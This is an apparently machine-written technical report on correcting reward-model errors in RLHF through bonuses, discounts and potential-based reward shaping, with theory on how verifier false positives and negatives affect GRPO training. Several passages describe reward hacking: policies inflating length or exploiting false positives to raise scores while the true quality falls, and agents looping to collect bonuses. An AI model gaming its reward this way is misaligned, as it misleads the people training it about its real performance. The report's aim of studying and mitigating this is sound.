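# Correcting a reward model's errors by reward shaping: bonuses for undervalued responses and discounts for overvalued ones

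## How reward models misjudge responses, and what reward shaping is

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kind that scores well. Some good responses score too low and some poor ones too high, and the language model learns from these errors too. Developers can gather more human judgements and retrain the reward model, or they can leave it unchanged and adjust its scores before the language model trains on them, with a bonus for responses the reward model may have undervalued or a discount for those it may have overvalued. Adjusting the scores is a form of reward shaping, a practice older than language models. Bonuses have so far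 proved easier to set than discounts, partly because of how reward models arrive at their scores and partly because of how training uses them.

### How a reward model learns to score

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect human judgements and fit a network to them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual procedure. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and mark which they prefer, often on a graded scale that developers then reduce to a bare choice. The network is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score r. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which gives the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j as

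P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A score of 0.3 from such a model is therefore high or low only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The human labels are relative too. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, and that annotators may have to compare two right responses or two wrong ones.

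Some reward models learn from absolute labels instead. Annotators can rate a single response from 1 to 5, or a program can mark an answer correct or incorrect, and the network can learn to predict the rating or mark. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, the study that tried a bonus for reasoning phrases on low-scored responses, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) turned pairwise comparisons into absolute labels. They labelled the response that humans had judged more helpful in each pair 1 and the other 0, then trained the network to predict the label. Scores from such a model have a natural midpoint at 0.5, but the weaker of two excellent responses gets the same training label as a useless one.

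### How the score drives training

The model in training is the policy: for any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. At each step it samples some responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters θ according to

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(response | prompt).

The first factor, A, is the advantage, which is the response's reward minus an estimate of what the policy usually earns on that prompt, called the baseline. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. A positive advantage therefore reinforces the response, and a negative one suppresses it. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Even a response with a fairly high reward loses probability if the policy usually does better on that prompt.

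Most experiments on reward errors use one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a value function, a separate network trained alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come at each token (a word or piece of a word). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) omits that network, which is typically as large as the policy, and estimates the baseline from the scores of a group of responses to the same prompt, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes the advantage's size but not its sign.

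Most RLHF runs add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. The reward becomes r − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models produce identical distributions and grows as the policy puts weight on text that is improbable under the starting model. Many runs on reasoning tasks leave the penalty out, as Lv and colleagues did in their mathematics experiments.

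### What counts as an error

A reward model approximates the true reward, which is the score that the designer would give with full knowledge, and its score is wrong when the two differ. The simplest case is a verifier, meaning any program or model that marks a response right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, uses r* for the intended reward and r̃ for the verifier's reward. A false positive is a response with r* = 0 and r̃ = 1, and a false negative has r* = 1 and r̃ = 0. For example, a checker that compares strings may produce a false negative by rejecting "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". At least one language model acting as judge has produced a false positive by approving a response that was only a colon.

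A reward model returns a continuous score, so false negatives and false positives can be defined only relative to a chosen threshold τ. A false negative is a good response that scores below τ, and a false positive is a poor one that scores above it. A good response with a score of 0.45 is therefore a false negative at τ = 0.5 but is judged correctly at τ = 0.4. For a Bradley–Terry model, any τ is arbitrary because the scores have no fixed zero. Lv and colleagues could use 0.5, but they also observed that less accurate reward models produce scores clustered around 0.5, where a small change can move a response across the threshold.

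The true reward, r*, is hard to define. Even in mathematics, as Gupta and Joshi note, the designer has to choose whether r* stands for a correct final answer or for valid reasoning. A correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive only if r* stands for valid reasoning. On open-ended tasks, people disagree about which response is better. Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Readers can't look up the answer, as they could for a question about who is president. People's preferences also change over time and depend on how an interface displays the options.

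In a footnote, Lv and colleagues define an "objectively" good response as one that, when rewarded, eventually improves performance on the test set. This definition works for judging a method after training, but it cannot sort individual responses during training. The test results in their open-ended experiments also depended on judgments, made by GPT-4o and human evaluators. In such settings, calling a score a false positive means that a more trusted judge would disagree with it.

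### Reward hacking

The two errors develop differently during training because the policy changes what it writes in response to them. A false negative makes the policy write a good response less often, while a false positive makes it write a poor one more often. If the poor response scored highly because of a feature the policy can learn to produce, such as length or a confident tone, the policy produces more of that feature, and an error that was rare at first can become the usual case. Gupta and Joshi call this kind of false positive exploitable.

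Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the true one. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, for example, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on raw reward-model scores. The scores kept climbing, but a judge model rated fewer of the trained model's responses better than the starting model's. After one pass through the data, the judge preferred the trained model's answers in 0.37 per cent of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and their average length had more than doubled.

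This failure differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Here the policy learns to earn higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is the wrong target. The decline often comes late. Lambert reproduces an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained one reward model on each half. A policy trained against the first model initially scored higher with both, but after roughly 150,000 samples its further gains stopped carrying over to the second.

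A stronger KL penalty helps. When Fu and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward-model score fell and the judge's preference for the trained model rose. But the penalty applies to every departure from the starting model, including a departure towards a good response that the reward model undervalues.

### Shaping, compensation and discount

The simplest form of reward shaping replaces the reward r with r′ = r + F, where F expresses a designer's belief about good behaviour. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a soccer-playing agent given extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Designers can also cap the score or transform it with a nonlinear function. In this report, reward shaping includes both added terms and transformed scores, provided that the model producing the score is unchanged.

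Designers shape rewards for two conflicting purposes. The older is to speed up learning. An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers add intermediate rewards to guide it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that in this classical setting the original objective remains the criterion for evaluation. The designer trusts the original reward r and wants the shaping term F to leave the best policy unchanged. In practice, this often fails. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, judged that 13 of 19 published reward functions for self-driving cars included shaping. One example was a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. They warn that shaping can visibly speed up learning while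 lowering the best performance the agent can reach, without the designer noticing.

The other purpose is repair. The designer believes that r is faulty and wants to change which policy is best. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) expresses the true reward as the faulty reward plus a correction g, so repairing the reward means finding g. A designer shaping for speed wants a guarantee that F leaves the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee would make a repair pointless. Knox and colleagues remark that true reward and shaping reward are harder to tell apart when nobody has supplied the true objective. This is normally the case with reward models for open-ended text. Repair also carries a risk, because each added term gives the policy something new to exploit, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes.

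Lv and colleagues distinguish two corrections. Compensation adds reward to responses that the reward model may have scored too low, and a discount reduces the reward of responses that it may have scored too high. They tested compensation and left open how large the discount should be. Both corrections are uncertain because, during training, a designer can see that a score is low or high but not whether it is wrong.

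### Four responses to one prompt

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt. The reward model scores each response, and a program gives each a reasoning-phrase score by looking for listed phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking the answer. The threshold is 0.5. The baseline is the group mean, as in GRPO, but the advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation. The mean of the four reward-model scores is (0.80 + 0.30 + 0.70 + 0.20)/4 = 0.50.

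| Response | True quality | Reward-model score | Reasoning-phrase score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 0.80 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| B | good (false negative) | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| C | poor (false positive) | 0.70 | 0.2 | +0.20 |
| D | poor | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.30 |

Training correctly reinforces A and suppresses D, but it also suppresses B, a good response, and reinforces C, a poor one, just as strongly.

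Someone who knew the true qualities could fix this by adding 0.40 to B's reward and subtracting 0.40 from C's. The mean would stay at 0.50 and both advantages would change sign, to +0.20 for B and −0.20 for C. With the bonus alone, the mean would rise to 0.60 and both responses would have an advantage of +0.10. Training would then reinforce B, but it would also still reinforce C, though less than before.

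Without that knowledge, a designer can't tell from the reward-model score alone which responses it misjudges. Any transformation that keeps higher scores above lower ones preserves the order A, C, B, D, so C stays above B. A flat bonus for every score below 0.5 raises D as well as B, and a flat discount on every score above 0.5 lowers A as well as C. Telling B from D and A from C requires a second source of information. The reasoning-phrase score is one candidate, but in this example it sets C well below A and separates B from D by only 0.1. The problem for every method of correction is therefore whether a designer can raise the reward for B and lower it for C without knowing which is which.

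## Theorems on which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and gave no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal.

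Klassen (2016) simplifies the case in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* to a few states leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 point per round trip and, given unlimited time, collects more than the goal is worth. Subtracting 3 points for every step in the wrong direction fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

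### Potential-based shaping

The general form of this fix uses the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in a state s, chooses an action, moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and the action, and receives a reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

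The designer now gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the designer can add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every transition without changing which policies are optimal. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the potential climbs in steps of 3 on the way to the goal, so the agent pays back on the way down what it earned on the way up.

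To see why this works, add up the shaping rewards along a path. Over three steps, through states s₀ to s₃, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Over N steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs* that in an endless episode with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term approaches zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so the expected total reward of every policy changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

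Klassen's slides give another proof, which connects the theorem to the advantage. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the differences between actions' values, and hence the advantages, stay the same. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

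Episodes that end need one more condition, because the term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer vanishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The first earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. The second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, shaping makes the first ending worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first for any γ above 10/99. Cancelling the shaping reward on the last step alone does not help, since the same unequal potentials can occur one step earlier. Grześ instead sets Φ to zero in whatever state the episode stops, so that the final step subtracts all the potential the agent has accumulated.

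Under that condition, a potential that incorrectly measures how close a state is to the goal can slow training, but it can't change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) depends on this guarantee.

### The converse, and what it assumes

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any added reward F that is not potential-based, there are some transitions and original rewards for which F changes the best policy. A designer therefore can't guarantee that F will leave the best policy unchanged without assuming something further about the process. F may still leave it unchanged in a particular task. For example, a bonus of 1 point on a route that is 50 points worse than the best one doesn't change which route is best.

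Jenner and colleagues showed that partial knowledge of the transitions often gives a designer no more freedom in choosing added rewards. They represent this knowledge as a list of possible transitions and ask which added rewards preserve the optimum for every process that fits the list and for every original reward. Potential-based rewards are still the only ones, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, two different actions can lead to them. Text generation meets this condition because each choice of token produces a different text. Its transitions are also fully known, so only the original reward can vary, and when that reward comes from a learned model, it is the part the designer is least sure of.

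*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses rewards written by a language model, which do not have the potential-based form, and explicitly offers no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged. A milestone bonus may change which path the agent prefers, even if the agent can collect it only once, and a bonus on every step may favour long paths or delay the end of the task. In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller that decides what a language-model agent does next, such as retrieving a document, checking a result or revising a draft. They proved that a bonus for a particular action can change the optimal policy, and warned that rewarding checks or revisions may encourage unnecessary ones. They therefore rewarded only the quality of the finished task. A bonus for reasoning phrases, like the one Lv and colleagues tried, could also change the optimal policy and encourage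 unnecessary phrases.

### Shaping as a head start

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that a potential has little effect once learning is complete. The result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and, after each step, moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. The paper compares two such learners. One starts with the table Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward F, while the other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward.

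If both learners have the same experiences, they make identical updates, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters the first learner's update through its reward and the second's through its starting values. Their Q-values in a state s therefore always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action. Both learners behave alike under any rule that picks actions by the differences between Q-values, as nearly all rules do.

A potential is a set of initial guesses that experience gradually overwrites. These guesses can greatly affect how fast the learner improves. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, a learner whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. In a deterministic environment, optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial time. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because the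 learner would then only have to estimate zeros. But a potential-based bonus loses its effect as training continues, whereas a bonus meant to repair a faulty reward has to keep its effect however long training runs.

### Attempts to make any advice safe

Advice is often awkward to express as a potential. Suppose an expert wants to encourage an action a in two states, s₁ and s₂, and gives both state–action pairs a potential of 1. If a leads from s₁ to s₂, the change in potential from the first pair to the second is zero (with γ = 1), so the advice adds no reward. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives this example and proposes a way to translate advice into a potential automatically.

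Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that takes any advice reward R† and, alongside the main task, learns a second value function Φ from −R†. It uses the changing estimates of Φ as the potential. Once these estimates settle, the shaping reward equals R† on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the optimal policy would stay the same if Φ started at zero. If that had been right, designers could have added any bonus without changing the optimal policy.

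The first test used a 20 × 20 grid with a reward only in the far corner, and the advice was a bonus for every move right or down. An agent that received this bonus directly got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered a loop that kept earning the bonus, much as the bicycle agent had. An agent that received the advice through the learned potential learned faster than one without advice. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, adding the bonus directly did less harm because going round a loop there keeps the pole up. But an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have earned no bonus, so the best behaviour in the original task was no longer the best under the new reward.

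Five years later, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found a flaw in the proof (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). The shaped Q-values differ from the true ones by the current value of Φ, so its initial value is the right correction only for the first state and action of a run. They tested the original method on a 2 × 2 grid with an "expert" who rewarded moves away from the goal. It failed to converge to the optimal policy, even with extra exploration.

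Adding the current Φ back whenever the agent chose an action restored the optimal policy, but useful advice then slowed learning. Positive advice keeps pushing Φ further below zero, so adding it back subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

Behboudian and colleagues propose an alternative that does not change the reward. The agent learns one value function from the original reward and another from the advice. The second also influences its choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning and bad advice did no lasting damage. The method makes sense when the designer trusts the original reward. It would not correct a faulty reward model's errors, because by the end of training the agent would be following the uncorrected scores.

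### A wider map of reward changes

Potential-based shaping is one of several changes to a reward function that can leave behaviour unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies these changes by what they preserve. The widest class contains every change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. This class includes potential-based shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive constant, and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward.

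Which reward changes leave the policy unchanged depends on the policy that training aims for. An optimal policy uses only the best actions, so it stays optimal under every change in the widest class. A softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it also depends on how much better one action is than another, and fewer changes leave it unchanged.

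| Change to the reward | Optimal policies | Softmax policies |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | unchanged | unchanged |
| Redistribution among an action's outcomes, same expected reward | unchanged | unchanged |
| Multiplication by a positive constant | unchanged | usually change |
| Other changes that keep the same actions optimal | unchanged | usually change |

The redistribution row does not apply to text generation, because each token has exactly one outcome. Skalse and colleagues also showed that people cannot detect a potential-based term from comparisons of whole trajectories if its potential is the same at every starting state. This holds even with unlimited comparisons, provided they follow an exponential rule like the Bradley–Terry model. Such a term adds the same constant to every trajectory's total, so it has no more effect on comparisons than the arbitrary zero of reward-model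 scores.

### A whole response as one episode

A language model's response fits the framework token by token. In the formulation that *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Suppose the reward model scores the response after its last token, and let γ = 1, so that a reward counts equally wherever it falls. For a prompt x and a finished response y, the shaping rewards add up to

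Φ(x, y) − Φ(x).

Grześ's condition sets the potential of a finished response to zero. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(x) for every response to the prompt x, regardless of its content or length, so the difference in reward between any two responses doesn't change. With a group-mean baseline, as in GRPO, the constant cancels, so the response-level advantages don't change either.

Compensation and discounts are meant to change those differences. In the earlier example of four responses, a designer wants to raise B, a good response with a score of 0.30, relative to C, a poor one with a score of 0.70. No potential-based reward can do that, and the theorem does not cover any bonus or discount that differs between responses to the same prompt.

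Writing a bonus as a difference in potentials does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same if the potential can be nonzero at the end of a response. A designer could write any bonus in this form by setting Φ(x, y) equal to the bonus for each finished response and setting the potential to zero everywhere else. Each finished response is a separate terminal state, so, as in Grześ's example with two endings, the potentials can give the worse response the higher total reward.

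Bonuses that the theorem doesn't cover can still be useful. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a model to score the quality of whole reasoning traces, using only traces that had led to correct answers. Adding its scores to the reward in reinforcement learning improved results by up to 3.9 per cent. This improvement is evidence that the added reward favoured better responses, but not that it left the best policy unchanged.

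Potential-based shaping can still give the policy earlier feedback on which tokens within a response helped. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes this use for a network that models response length during generation. The shaping spreads information from the end of the response over its tokens without changing the final criterion. The paper advises keeping the network fixed during training because the standard guarantee does not directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy.

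Whether a bonus changes the best policy depends on the objective. If the objective is only to maximise the score, the best policy always writes the top-scoring response, so a bonus changes that policy only if it puts a different response on top. Raising B from 0.30 to 0.36 would leave A, at 0.80, in first place. The bonus would still change the advantages during training, and so what the policy learns in a run of limited length. With a KL penalty, any bonus that differs between responses changes the best policy, however small it is.

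### How far a bonus moves the optimum under a KL penalty

With the penalty, the policy π maximises, for each prompt,

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sums run over all responses y and π₀ is the starting model, or reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

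r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0,

and rearranging gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum is the reference policy tilted towards responses with high rewards. The formula is much older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s, and remarks that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

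*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique by rewriting the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), where the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged because the constant cancels between the numerator of π* and Z. A bonus that differs between responses doesn't cancel, so it changes the optimum whenever the reference policy gives those responses some probability.

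Adding a bonus b to one response multiplies its weight by exp(b/β) and leaves the other weights unchanged, so its odds against all the other responses rise by that factor. If b = 0.06, a tenth of B's reasoning-phrase score of 0.6, and β = 0.05, the factor is exp(1.2), or about 3.3. The table shows the effect of the same bonus on a response that would otherwise have a probability of 10 per cent.

| KL strength β | Factor on the odds for b = 0.06 | New probability |
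|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 403 | 98% |

The effect of a bonus depends only on the ratio b/β, so a bonus that is modest in one training run can dominate another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce. In that limit, which corresponds to training without a penalty, a bonus changes the optimal policy only if it changes which of those responses score highest. Lv and colleagues trained on mathematics without a penalty, so the exponential formula doesn't describe those runs. When there is a penalty, the formula describes the optimum that an algorithm such as PPO approximates, which a real run may never reach.

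A factor of 3.3 makes little difference here because gaps between scores also affect probabilities exponentially. Suppose the reference policy makes the four responses equally likely and β is 0.05. The optimum then gives A about 88 per cent of the probability, C about 12 per cent and B only 0.004 per cent. The bonus of 0.06 raises B to 0.013 per cent. To become as likely as C, B would need a bonus of 0.40, which multiplies its odds by nearly 3,000. D, a poor response with a reasoning-phrase score of 0.5, would get a bonus of 0.05 under the same rule. The ratio of B to D would therefore rise by only 22 per cent, because D's bonus is almost as large as B's.

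A discount follows the same formula with the sign reversed, but it acts on responses that already have most of the probability. Taking 0.06 off C cuts its share from 12 per cent to 4. Taking 0.06 off A by mistake cuts A's share from 88 per cent to 69, and nearly all of that loss goes to C, the overvalued response, more than doubling its share. A misplaced bonus of about the same size on D has almost no effect at the optimum in this example.

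Invariance theorems can't be used to choose among these corrections, because each theorem takes the original reward as given, errors included. If a reward model ranks C first, potential-based shaping leaves C first, and a well-chosen potential may only help the policy find C sooner. This would hold even for a potential built from the true quality of every partial response, because that potential must also be zero once the response is complete. A correction that raises B above C loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and whether the new optimum is better depends on how closely the bonus or discount matches the reward model's actual errors.

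## Theory of what the two kinds of error do to learning

Whether a bonus or a discount is worth its risks depends partly on how much damage uncorrected reward errors do. The simplest theory treats the errors as random. A verifier accepts each poor response with probability ρ+, the false-positive rate, and rejects each good one with probability ρ−, the false-negative rate. These probabilities depend only on whether the response is good or poor, and each decision is independent of the others.

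### Random flips and the factor J

Good responses earn 1 − ρ− on average and poor ones earn ρ+. With r* for the true reward (1 or 0) and r̃ for the verifier's, as before, one formula covers both:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ+ + J r*, where J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the gap between the two averages. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts good and poor responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts poor responses more often.

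Let ρ+ be the verifier's false positive rate, ρ− its false negative rate, and J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−. If a share p of the policy's responses is good, the average reward is ρ+ + Jp. Subtracting this average as a baseline cancels ρ+ and leaves an expected advantage of J(1 − p) for a good response and −Jp for a poor one. A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p, so random errors shrink the learning signal by the factor J. A verifier with 10% false positives and 40% false negatives has J = 0.5, as does one with the rates swapped, so both halve the signal. By this measure, false positives and false negatives do equal damage.

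Standard GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ = ρ+ + Jp. The expected gap between a good response's advantage and a poor one's is therefore J/σ. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gap never exceeds the gap under a perfect verifier. Because σ depends on the two error rates separately, the gap can differ even when J is the same. With p = 0.3, the gap is 2.18 without errors, 1.15 with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.4, and 1.01 with those rates swapped. When more than half of the responses are good, false negatives shrink the gap more than false positives do.

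### Where training ends up

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to predict a whole training run. They consider one prompt, sort the policy's responses into good and poor, and average out the randomness of sampling, an approach known as a mean-field approximation. In its simplest form, their equation for the share of good responses is

dp/dt = η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the effect of sampled responses on the log-odds of a good response, and the other from converting log-odds back into a probability.

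Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way the share of good responses moves. If J is positive, the share rises towards 1 however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero, the share has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, it falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", because errors delay the outcome without changing it. Progress is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, and a policy that never produces a good response to a prompt cannot learn to produce one this way.

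A KL penalty changes the end point. Training now stops where the reward's push towards good responses balances the penalty for leaving the starting model, and a smaller J weakens the push. Rad and colleagues find that a positive J leaves the policy better than the starting model but short of perfect. With J at zero the policy stays where it started, and with a negative J it ends up worse. El Mansouri and colleagues derive the balance for GRPO, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero:

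log[p/(1 − p)] = log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + J/(βσ),

where p₀ is the starting model's share of good responses. They prove that random errors lower this end point, so longer training cannot recover the loss. The size of the loss depends on β. If p₀ is 0.3 and the rates are (0.1, 0.4), p settles at about 0.55 for β = 1, while a perfect verifier would let it approach 1. For β = 0.1 it settles above 0.999, so in this model a weak penalty makes the permanent loss negligible.

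### An experiment at equal J

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used GRPO on 10,239 problems, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. Unit tests determined whether each response was correct, and the researchers flipped these results at random at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of 594 validation problems at the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

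| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J, with almost no change when J is zero. The runs were too short to show whether a noisy verifier eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one.

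The two rows with J = 0.3 differ only in the kind of error, and false positives do more harm. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast the last poor responses disappear late in training, but their formulas imply that false negatives slow their disappearance more. The share of poor responses eventually falls as 1/t² without false negatives but only as 1/t with them. Late in training nearly every response is good, so most of the remaining variation in reward comes from wrongly rejecting good ones.

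The factor J/σ gives a better explanation, because the model was still failing most problems. On a prompt where 12.8 per cent of responses are good, J/σ is 2.3 times as large for the verifier that makes only false negatives. With groups of eight responses, its lead falls to about 25 per cent, because that verifier would reject all eight in nearly three-quarters of groups, and a group with identical rewards gives no signal. This explanation applies only while good responses are a minority, so the result may not carry over to easier tasks.

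The comparison also depends on flipping each response's reward separately. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) analyses errors that affect a whole group at once. One random draw decides whether the verifier rejects all the good responses in a group, and another decides whether it accepts all the poor ones. If neither error occurs, the advantages are correct. If both occur, every advantage has the wrong sign, and if only one occurs, all rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. The average advantage is again J times the correct one. Swapping the two error rates leaves these probabilities unchanged, so an experiment with this design cannot show which error is worse.

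### The ceiling on choosing an accepted response

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged, samples N responses and submits one that the verifier accepts. In this setting, random errors do lasting harm even without a KL penalty.

The verifier accepts a response with probability μ = p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+, where the first term counts good responses and the second counts poor ones. Suppose the system picks at random among the accepted responses, or submits nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that it submits a good response with probability

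[1 − (1 − μ)ᴺ] × p(1 − ρ−)/μ.

The first factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one response, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The second is the share of accepted responses that are good, which N does not affect. The ceiling for very large N is therefore

p(1 − ρ−) / [p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+].

The table compares two verifiers with J = 0.5 when 30 per cent of responses are good.

| Rates | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 10 | Ceiling |
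|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ+ 0.1, ρ− 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| ρ+ 0.4, ρ− 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The verifier with more false positives does better with up to three samples because it rejects fewer good responses. It does worse from four samples on, and more sampling barely helps.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue from a similar formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that false positives cap performance while false negatives only slow the search. Their theorem considers each error with the other's rate set to zero. When both occur, the ceiling on performance depends on the ratio ρ+/(1 − ρ−), so false negatives lower it too. With ρ+ at 0.1, for example, raising ρ− from 0 to 0.4 lowers the ceiling from 0.81 to 0.72. False negatives leave the ceiling unchanged only when ρ+ is zero. But reducing false positives can still matter more. When ρ+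 is 0.1 and ρ− is 0.4, halving ρ+ raises the ceiling to 0.84, while removing every false negative raises it only to 0.81.

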